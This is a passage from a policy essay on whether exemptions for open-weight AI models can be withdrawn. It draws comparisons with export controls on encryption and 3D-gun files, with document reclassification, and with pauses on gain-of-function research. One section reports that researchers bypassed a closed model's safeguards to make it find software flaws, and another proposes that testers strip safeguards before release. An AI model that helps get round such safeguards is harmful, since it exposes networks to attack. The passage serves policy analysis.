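An end date would still affect anyone who needs permission for something new. For example, Heron's developer could not publish Heron 2 under the expired exemption. Permission to host models could also expire, which would have the same limited effect as a hosting ban.

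Old stocks of methyl bromide raised a similar but milder problem. Farmers and dealers held gas produced before 2005, and the American government planned to let them trade it. The treaty's members asked governments to report, where they could, how much was on hand on January 1, 2005 (UNEP's *Reporting accounting framework for critical uses of methyl bromide*), and to count available stocks against new allowances. The stocks also shrank with use. Nobody can count the copies of Heron, and running the model does not use them up.

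Congress let investigators keep using the expired surveillance powers in old cases, and the Librarian left older phones exempt, though neither had to. Existing copies of model weights remain usable whether or not the law exempts them, so developers also learn from the end date how long they have left to publish. Phone buyers had 90 days' notice in 2012. Leading open models now come out about once a month, so the same notice would allow about three more.

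## Export controls and information that is already public

Export controls are the US government's usual tool for acting quickly against a model. They cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and BIS can tighten them in days. But under an older exemption, they mostly stop applying to information once it is public. BIS has made two exceptions to this, for encryption software and for files used to make guns. Both are examples of a government trying to control something people already have.

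### How publication takes weights out of the rules

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is not "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website, putting it in an open library or handing it out at an open conference is enough. Without this exclusion, a professor who put a paper online would be exporting its contents to every country, including those under embargo.

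Suppose BIS wants to keep Heron's weights out of foreign hands. Three questions decide whether somebody needs a licence to send them abroad:

1. Are the weights subject to the regulations?
2. If so, does an entry on the control list or a letter from BIS require a licence for them?
3. If so, will BIS grant a licence for this recipient?

In December, a month before publication, only the developer has the weights. They are unpublished American technology, so the answer to the first question is yes. The control list has no category for weights now that the AI Diffusion Rule is gone, but BIS can send the company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS uses such letters to avoid the delay of rulemaking and has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Once it receives a letter, the company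 needs a licence to send Heron's weights to a customer in Brazil. It also needs one to give them to a Brazilian engineer in its California office, because releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US counts as an export to that person's country.

In January the company publishes the weights, so the answer to the first question becomes no and the other two no longer arise. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the main rules behind these letters covers any item subject to the regulations. Heron is no longer such an item. Anyone may now send it to Brazil without a licence, although the same file needed one in December.

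WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), another law firm's account, noted that many open-weight models would count as published "depending on the terms of their license". If anyone may download a model but nobody may pass it on, it might still be subject to the regulations. As with the EU's exemption, the developer qualifies by giving up the right to stop people copying the model, which it would need for a recall.

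A company might even escape a control by publishing. According to an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it made no difference under the export rules that a scientist's Department of Energy grant required the department's clearance before publication, though other laws might punish the scientist for publishing without it. By the same reasoning, a company that received a letter from BIS about its closed weights could post them publicly without violating the export rules. Trying this would be reckless, since BIS could reply that the weights were under control when the company posted them.

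### Encryption software

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed permission from the State Department. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years, and PGP had users all over the world by the time prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

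The State Department also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 it told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included the source code of several ciphers, but not a disk containing that code. PGP's supporters took advantage of this by printing the program's source code as books and shipping them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the software.

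The controls had much more effect on companies with products to sell. Netscape offered Americans a browser that used 128-bit encryption keys, while the version for most foreign customers used 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying them one by one faced 2^88 times as many with the American version. In 1995 a French researcher used spare computers to break a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days. For several years the controls probably kept strong encryption out of the software that most foreigners used, which was somewhat useful to American intelligence agencies, but they didn't stop anyone who wanted strong encryption from downloading PGP.

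Foreign companies also supplied encryption that US companies were restricted from exporting. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the US. American software companies complained that they were losing sales, and online shopping needed strong encryption everywhere.

The U.S. government loosened its controls on encryption exports in stages. At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved control over commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In January 2000, Commerce let people post encryption source code on the internet if they told the government where to find it, and let companies export most consumer encryption products after a single review. It dropped the notice requirement for standard encryption in 2021. Published encryption software is still subject to export rules unless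 it meets certain conditions, but most programmers can now meet them by making their source code public.

If weights followed the same course, a control would slow large companies such as Amazon and Meta for some years while volunteers and foreign laboratories carried on. The control might still be worth having if the main danger came from what ordinary people use. But the people most likely to use Heron for break-ins will go to some trouble to get it, as the early users of PGP did.

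### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 a Texas company called Defense Distributed posted the files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol made on a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to remove them while officials decided whether posting them was an unlicensed export of weapons. The company complied, but copies were already on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site outside the US.

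Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the files were speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let it post more files while the case continued. The judges reasoned that even if the government eventually won, whatever the company had posted in the meantime "would remain online essentially forever". They noted that the Liberator files were still available on foreign sites. Model weights published under a provisional exemption would also remain online after the exemption was withdrawn.

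The Trump administration settled the case in 2018 and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files. On July 31, hours before the settlement would have allowed publication, a judge in Seattle blocked it at the request of several states. Gun-rights groups posted the files on another website the same day. The company later sold its files to customers in the US, because the export rules did not stop it from distributing them to Americans.

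In January 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export rules to Commerce's. This would have ended controls on the gun files, since Commerce's rules exclude published information. Officials therefore added an exception, section 734.7(c). Under it, a file stays controlled even after it is posted online if it is in an electronic format and ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce a gun or its frame or receiver. A further lawsuit by the states delayed the change for the files until 2021, when an appeals court ruled that Congress had barred judges from reviewing the move.

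The files stayed available throughout. The exception gives American companies that want to stay in business a reason to comply, and Defense Distributed's site checks that its customers are in the US, but other sites do not. New designs also come from abroad. In March 2020, the month the new rules took effect, a designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can make without any regulated gun parts. Rebels in Myanmar have since built and used it.

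BIS could write a similar one-paragraph exception for weights, perhaps for models that pass a test of hacking ability. Heron's developer would then need a licence to post Heron 2 for open download, so the exception would work well for withdrawing the exemption from future releases. It would also partly withdraw the exemption for the old Heron, because an American site that kept offering it to foreigners would be exporting it.

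The exception would achieve little abroad. American technology remains subject to US export rules after it leaves the country, so a student in Jakarta who passed on Heron might break American law, but BIS would be unlikely to find out. The rules also generally cover foreign-made items in the US, so a copy of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on an American server could need a licence to leave the country. Foreign users would avoid this restriction by downloading the model from China.

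The exception would also do nothing about criminals in the US, because export controls let Americans share controlled files with each other. A gang in Ohio could legally get Heron from a site that checked its customers' nationality. The Just Security essay on export controls makes the same objection and argues that such controls are unlikely to reduce foreign risk much. A court might also treat the exception as a licensing scheme for speech.

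### Reclassifying released documents

The US government also has a rule for reclassifying its own published secrets, which depends on whether they can be recovered. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, an agency may reclassify information it has properly declassified and released only under certain conditions. The agency head must personally approve the decision in writing, after a review of each document, because reclassification is needed to prevent significant and demonstrable damage to national security. The agency must also be able to recover the information reasonably, "without bringing undue attention" to it.

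Under the regulations that implement the order, reasonable recovery means that the agency knows most of the people who have the information, can contact them, and can get every form of it back from them. If the documents were in a public archive or reading room, the agency must be able to withdraw them.

The condition about attention came from experience. In 2006 the historian Matthew Aid discovered that agencies had been quietly removing documents from the open shelves of the National Archives. In 1996 the State Department had published one of them, a 1948 memo about a CIA plan to drop leaflets from balloons over communist countries. An official audit found that agencies had withdrawn at least 25,315 records, and that about a quarter of those in its sample clearly should not have been withdrawn. Aid had already copied some of the documents, and the scandal brought them far more readers than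 they had on the shelf.

Heron fails this test on every point. Its developer does not know who most of the 60,000 downloaders are, could not make them return anything, and would attract attention by trying, because attackers would learn from a deletion order which model to look for. A more limited release might pass. When Meta gave LLaMA only to researchers who applied, it had their names and their agreement to its terms, so until the weights leaked, it could in principle have asked for every copy back.

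The rule applies only to the government's own documents, and officials can accept losing control of a 1948 memo more easily than of a model that helps people make weapons. But it requires officials to show that taking information back would work before they try, which neither the American nor the European rules on AI do. This requirement is about whether the information can be recovered, not whether the public has a right to it.

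### The June 2026 order

BIS's controls had far more effect on Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and switched both off worldwide when the order arrived three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws.

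Mayer Brown reports that the order relied on two powers, one to set interim controls on emerging technologies and the other to stop items from reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to BIS's long-standing position on remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.

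The government needed this broad reading because people use closed models without receiving the weights. Rozenshtein considers the weights the cleanest fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users. Export controls therefore apply most clearly to weights that the developer keeps, and hardly at all to weights that anyone can download.

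On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In the meantime, the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Because Fable 5 was closed, all its users got the classifier at once and could not opt out.

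The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the technique exposed none of the model's special abilities. When it tested other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

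*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, concludes from the reversal that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That may be right, but the government lifted the order after getting a new safeguard and promises of earlier access to future models, so it could also regard the order as a success. The government also did not always need an order. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in the same weeks because the government asked.

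### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only if they target chokepoints, meaning suppliers that users cannot easily avoid and that the government can regulate. The weights no longer provide a chokepoint once they are published.

Advanced chips are the best remaining candidate for export controls. A company that wants to train a successor to Heron, or run Heron itself for millions of customers, needs thousands of them, and few companies can make them. The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies follows this logic. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* is sceptical of controls in general but accepts that they still impose costs and delays when applied to the machines that make advanced semiconductors. These controls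 affect how many new models appear and how widely people can use them.

Controls also work when applied to the developer before publication. The June order worked this way, and a new exception to the published exclusion would too.

Khawam's argument therefore supports export controls as a way to affect future models and large-scale use. It gives little support for ending an exemption for open weights in order to control models already released under it.

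### Do controls push users to foreign models?

Z.AI released its open model GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order, and advertised it as borderless. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe the release as the market's reply to Washington. The day after the release, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that when access can vanish overnight, every foreign government and business learns that depending on American AI is risky. They expect customers to turn to open models, most of which are Chinese.

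Z.AI cannot have built GLM-5.2 in response to the order, because training a model takes far longer than a day. The order was good advertising for a model Z.AI was about to release anyway. GLM-5.2 was much weaker at hacking than the best closed models, but most customers do not want to attack networks and may only need a model that writes good software.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to the routing service OpenRouter, where Chinese open models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise came before June, while anybody could still use American models through an ordinary account, so the order cannot explain it. Low prices probably explain much more. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they sign up to compare models and switch between them, so a bank with a long contract for Claude would not show up there.

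The figures show that users have alternatives. In the 1990s, a foreign customer who wanted strong encryption in a polished product often had to wait for a local company to make one, whereas a customer who lost access to Fable 5 could download a Chinese model the same evening. The Just Security essay argues that restricting American open models would similarly redirect users without slowing China, and notes that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year.

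*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the dispute as an old one. One side wants to keep American technology at home because it assumes that nobody else's will be as good. The other thinks that strict controls encourage competitors and would rather make American products the world standard. Which side is right about a particular model depends on whether anyone else can supply the same abilities. Many others could do so for the flaws in Amazon's report, but in June nobody else could supply the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

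A control on a model like Mythos 5 can therefore give defenders some time before open models catch up, but customers may take longer than that to come back. A ministry that rebuilds its software around Qwen because of one letter from Washington has little reason to rebuild it again when the letter is withdrawn.

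## Gain-of-function research: pauses, reviews and standing exceptions

Governments have had a similar problem with dangerous biological research. Since 2011, American officials have argued over experiments that make viruses and other germs more dangerous in order to study them. The government funds much of this work and can withdraw the money, but it cannot take back what scientists have already published.

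Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or improves an existing one. Most of it is harmless. The dispute concerns the small part that could make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. Researchers do this disputed work to learn which natural changes health officials should watch for. Dual-use research is a wider category of work done for a good purpose whose results someone could also use to cause harm.

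These experiments carry two risks. The altered germ may escape from the laboratory, and the published results may help somebody make a weapon. A government can avoid both by stopping an experiment before it starts. Once the results are published, it can still have the germ destroyed, but it can do very little about the paper.

### An exemption from 1985

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open American science, and they considered restricting what universities could publish. Scientists "fought hard" against this, according to the AIP physics editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*. In September 1985, President Reagan largely sided with them in directive NSDD-189.

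The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) covers federally funded fundamental research. This is basic and applied work whose results scientists intend to share widely, unlike product development or research that a company keeps to itself. The results stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (Reagan Library, 1985). Officials who want to keep a project secret must classify it, and according to COGR, an association of research universities, they are supposed to decide this before awarding the money.

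The exemption has no end date and no trigger, and any president could revoke it with a signature. The directive also allows restrictions that other laws impose. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the time, described a loophole through which the administration could still restrict research.

No president has revoked it. COGR noted in 2001 that it was still in force, and the Defense Department later told its agencies to follow it, in a memo reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. Stanford's guidance, *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated May 2025), still relies on it. It has probably lasted partly because it constrains the government little. Officials who worry about a project can classify it or refuse to fund it, as long as they notice the danger in time.

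The directive would not protect Heron's developer, because it is a company with a product. A university that trained a model on a federal grant and published the weights as a research result would have a better claim to protection.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 officials noticed too late that two teams had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams had funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it.

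Neither project was classified, so the government could only ask the authors and the journals for restraint. In December 2011 its advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals held the papers back during the debate. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year.

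Redaction would have worked only if health officials and vaccine researchers could still get the missing details. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing those details, and they favoured publishing the papers in full. In March the NSABB looked at revised versions and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

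Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the journals had sent the manuscripts to reviewers. Redaction might still have kept some details secret, because a conference talk reveals far less than a full account of the methods. But it would have required a list of trusted recipients, all of whom would have had to keep those details secret. Meta relied on a similar arrangement for LLaMA, and the weights leaked after about a week.

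### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government could restrict the export of Fouchier's manuscript, a legal power that the American government lacked or at least did not use. EU export rules cover technology that could help someone make weapons, and Dutch officials decided that Fouchier needed a licence to send it to *Science* in the US. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, much as American export law excludes published information. Erasmus Medical Center argued that both exemptions covered the manuscript, but applied for the licence under protest. It received the licence in April 2012 and went to court over whether it had needed one.

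In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government, reading the exemptions narrowly because the rules were meant to stop the spread of weapons. In July 2015 the Amsterdam appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds without deciding whether the licence had been necessary, and that question is still open. The government used its licensing power only to approve the paper.

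The officials only had to take a strict view of an exemption that scientists had taken for granted, not repeal it, and the university could not get a final answer within three years. The timing also helped the officials because the university still held the unpublished details. A licence requirement that arrived after June 2012 would have been too late to control those details.

### The 2014 pause

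American officials turned next to the funding of future experiments. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that in February 2013 they introduced new rules for research on some dangerous germs, including H5N1. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled several dangerous germs in incidents unrelated to gain-of-function work, and in October the White House announced a wider pause.

The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. Researchers already doing such work under government contracts had to stop, while those with grants were asked to stop.

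The pause did not cover the testing of viruses found in nature, flu surveillance, computer modelling, or work on single genes that could not produce a live virus, according to the U.S. Government's (2014) answers to researchers' questions. The head of a funding agency could also grant a project a written exception if the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. It sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), but the researchers could not be certain which projects stopped. Francis Collins, then NIH director, later put the number of affected projects at 21, of which 10 received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

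Nearly half of the projects therefore resumed before the pause ended. Critics can take this as evidence that the exception was too generous. But the pause may also have caught work it should not have covered, in which case the exceptions corrected a rule officials had written in a hurry.

Officials expected the policy review to take 12 months, but it took more than three years, ending in December 2017. The delay worked against the researchers because the pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. A similar delay in reviewing an exemption for open models would favor developers, who could keep publishing while officials decided.

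### Four projects in seven years

In January 2017 the White House recommended that agencies review any research expected to create or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" before funding it. The term means a germ that could cause a pandemic and that someone has made more contagious or more harmful. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, adopted such a review in December, which ended the pause. The Congressional Research Service found that no other department adopted one.

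Under its standing exceptions, the framework did not count pathogens found in nature as enhanced, and it left out surveillance and vaccine development and production. NIH, as the funding agency, also decided whether a proposal met the definition. If it thought a proposal did not, the department's reviewers never saw it.

By July 2025 NIH had referred four projects for review. The applicants changed three to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *High Risk Research* (2026). Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved germs and toxins on the government's dual-use list. Most of that work would not have made any germ or toxin more dangerous, so the comparison does not prove that NIH was hiding projects from review.

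The low number has other possible explanations. The definition was narrow, and NIH let applicants remove the part of a proposal that required a review. Some may therefore have dropped risky experiments early, which would make the framework more effective than the count suggests. GAO complained that the department did not publish enough about its reviews and the projects it supported, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which explanations are right.

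A disputed project in China shows why it mattered who decided which research the rules covered. NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so it was judging whether its own grant needed a stricter review. It concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered the work. Some scientists and officials thought that both should have. The Congressional Research Service describes both positions without choosing between them.

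### Should vaccine and surveillance work be exempt?

The scientists defend the exceptions mainly because reviews take time. Flu viruses change constantly, so manufacturers have to update their vaccines every year, and they often use altered strains because these grow better in production. If every such strain needed a review in Washington, the vaccine could miss the flu season. Surveillance laboratories handle large numbers of samples, and a long review of each unusual one would delay their warnings.

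Four of the eight experts GAO interviewed said gain-of-function research had helped lead to vaccines or treatments. Some scientists also value the bird flu papers because they identified changes that laboratories could look for in wild viruses. That use has become more relevant since H5N1 spread to American dairy cattle. GAO counted 41 confirmed human cases linked to dairy herds between 2024 and December 2025.

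The other four experts disagreed. One argued that companies develop vaccines against threats that appear in nature, and that nobody knows whether a laboratory-made strain will ever appear there. GAO found broad agreement that the research carried risks, but not on whether it had directly produced vaccines.

Critics also object that the exceptions depend on why a scientist makes a virus rather than on how dangerous the virus is. A strain made for vaccine work could escape as easily as any other, and an applicant can often describe the same experiment as either basic research or vaccine development.

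In February 2022 the government asked its advisory board to evaluate the 2017 framework and the rules on dual-use research (NSABB, 2023). The board advised ending the blanket exceptions for surveillance and vaccine work while keeping a way to handle urgent cases quickly. It also wanted the review to cover enhanced versions of germs not previously considered a pandemic threat.

The board's position is stronger than a demand for a ban because it does not depend on whether the research produces vaccines, since useful work could pass the review. But a fast track only helps if the reviewers work quickly, and the government had just spent three years on a process it had planned to finish in one year.

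Exemptions for open models could run into the same difficulty. A rule that exempted models published for research or network defense would depend on the developer's purpose, but Heron would be equally good at breaking into a hospital's network whatever that purpose was.

### From a review to a ban

In May 2024 the White House merged the older policies on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens into one. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new policy would put more studies through special review than before, though fewer than a proposal from the previous year would have. Agencies and universities had until May 6, 2025, to prepare.

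On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and told them to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a group that works to prevent biological attacks and accidents, found some of the order promising but thought it also threatened crucial research.

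In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH said it would accept no requests for exceptions this time, and it gave researchers 12 days to look for dangerous work in their own projects. It suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Scientists considered tuberculosis an odd target because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

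Forty organisations argued in a letter published by the microbiologists' society ASM (2025) that the suspensions made the US more vulnerable to disease. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, pointed out that all the suspended projects had already passed review under the existing rules.

The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for a new gain-of-function policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the policy and wanted strict limits, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

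The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks or is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily or evades vaccines, if this could seriously harm society. The policy covers all germs, not a fixed list. Research that only might produce such an outcome can get funding after an independent board has reviewed it. A scientist who fails to report banned work can lose federal funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

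The standing exceptions are now mostly matters of judgement. The policy does not prohibit developing essential vaccines and treatments, but their benefits have to be weighed against the risks. Surveillance has no separate exception, although work limited to collecting and studying wild viruses would not normally meet the definition. An urgent project can get a review within 30 days.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told CIDRAP, a news service on infectious diseases, that the government should pay for safer laboratories and training instead of banning useful work (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight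 of foreign collaboration*).

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects paused until the agencies had issued their own guidance and set up the review board. The board was due in October and the guidance in mid-November, though another passage of the policy allows the agencies until January 2027. Even under the November deadline, a project suspended in June 2025 would have waited 17 months for a process that was supposed to take four.

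### What funders could stop

The American government halted funding for gain-of-function research in 2014 and 2025, and both times it could also interrupt projects it had already approved. This retroactive withdrawal worked because laboratories depend on continued funding, whereas someone who has downloaded Heron can keep using it without further support from anyone.

None of these policies could affect the results of earlier research. In 2005 scientists published the complete genome of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic and rebuilt the virus in a secure laboratory. The 2026 policy bans federal funding for recreating extinct germs, but the genome remains in public databases. The bird flu papers have also been available since 2012, through both the 2014 pause and the 2025 suspension.

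The ban covers at least one danger before it exists. Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and some scientists fear they could threaten all other life. Nobody has made one, so there are no results to retrieve. But scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature, which is the usual difficulty with acting before there is evidence of harm.

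The policy also has limited reach over research that the government does not fund. It states that only Congress can stop all gain-of-function research by American organisations. Universities with federal life-science funding must report dangerous research paid for by others, so the government can press them, but a company that takes no federal money is only strongly encouraged to follow the rules. Scientists abroad can also continue this work. When flu researchers ended their voluntary halt in January 2013, those with American funding had to wait for new American rules, while some others could resume.

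This limit would matter even more for AI. The companies that publish leading open models fund them privately, and most of the companies are Chinese. A funding ban would mainly affect university laboratories, whose models are rarely the most capable.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

A paper is much harder to use than a model. Misusing the bird flu papers would require years of training, a suitable laboratory and a sample of the virus. US laboratories must also register with the government to hold certain dangerous germs. These obstacles remain after publication, so the government can act against people who would misuse the papers even though it cannot withdraw the papers.

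Model weights supply much of the skill needed to use them. A person who downloads Heron can rent a computer, type instructions and have a working tool the same day. GAO found no source that identified an accident or outbreak definitively caused by gain-of-function research, though some of its sources, and two of its experts, thought that COVID-19 might have been one. Even if the record is as good as most of them believe, it is weak evidence of what happens when the published item can perform most of the task itself. A regulator who cites biology to show that publication can be harmless should be especially careful about hacking, which requires no laboratory.

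Gain-of-function research also differs from open models because a dangerous germ can escape from a laboratory even if nobody publishes anything. Stopping an experiment therefore removes a risk that a licence for publication would not. The main danger from an open model starts when its developer posts the weights, so a rule that applies just before release can still prevent most of it.

The two cases are also becoming harder to separate, because AI models can explain a difficult paper and help with some of the practical problems that used to stop amateurs. The 2026 policy leaves a gap because it does not prohibit purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. Otherwise, the policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent. The 2014 pause also left out computer modelling, but computer models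 could do much less then.

The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. This provisional exemption is much like the one for open models. It has no published trigger for withdrawal, and officials must review the policy only once every four years. At the present rate of about one leading open model a month, developers would publish around 48 between reviews.

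## How to write an exemption that can be withdrawn

Many of the delays and gaps described above come from how officials wrote the exemptions. The American exemption has no published condition that would end it, and nobody has a deadline for deciding whether to end it. A legislature could do better with a few provisions, most of which already exist in other laws. Each has a drawback, and none would make it possible to recover a file that people have downloaded.

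### An expiry date instead of a review

An expiry date, unlike a review clause, requires the exemption's supporters to win a vote to keep it. It also leaves developers unsure whether they can publish a model they start training near the end of the term. The term has to be short, because at the present rate developers would publish about 120 leading open models in ten years.

The main objection to an end date is that it makes a generous exemption easier to pass. An end date is therefore a useful backstop in a law that also requires model testing, but a poor substitute for testing.

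Lawmakers can also put the expiry date on the restriction. Under the July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. This protects companies from orders that officials have forgotten about. But if an order against publishing weights lapsed for even a day, the developer could publish them, and renewing the order afterward would achieve very little.

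### Testing before publication

A test before publication can catch the first dangerous model, which a trigger based on published models always misses.

The testers have to strip the model's safeguards and fine-tune it for harmful tasks, since some users will do the same. Testing this way also makes it easier to leave hobbyists alone, because a hobbyist who later removes the safeguards adds little that the regulator does not already know about from the tests.

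The law also has to define what counts as dangerous without using a moving baseline. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does this only in part. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse its chatbot by pointing to what other chatbots say. But for help with weapons, the definition covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a downloadable Chinese model is publicly available.

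Finally, the law has to identify the models that need testing. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, took 8 × 10^24, less than a tenth of that. The bill would not cover it, no matter how well it could break into networks. The July text let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. A cheap automated test of what models can do would work better, although developers would learn to score just below the limit.

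### A notice period

Testers need time with the model, and American drug law has a useful precedent for providing it. A company may start a clinical trial 30 days after sending its application to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency orders it to hold off. A similar rule for open models would require a developer to notify the regulator before publishing and let the developer publish if the regulator did not object within a set period, so an overworked regulator could not block a model by ignoring it.

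The delay is a drawback for the developer. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days apart, so 45 days would be a long wait for a model that is replaced so quickly. The developer can recover some of the loss by selling access through its own service while it waits, as Moonshot did for 11 or 12 days each time.

The larger problem is that an inconclusive test would lead to publication by default. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, has the opposite default. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That is safer if the regulator is slow or unsure, but it makes the rule look more like a prior restraint. A law could allow the regulator one extension if the regulator explained in writing what it still needed to find out.

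### Vetted users first

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which the conditions for publishing weights become stricter as models become more capable. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they add that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users, for approved purposes in high-stakes fields. They compare this arrangement with restricted medical databases, but concede that it would need careful new design.

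Vetted access would let security companies and hospitals prepare before attackers had the model. If they found a serious flaw, the developer would still know whom to contact. But selected users can leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA. Licence terms also offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

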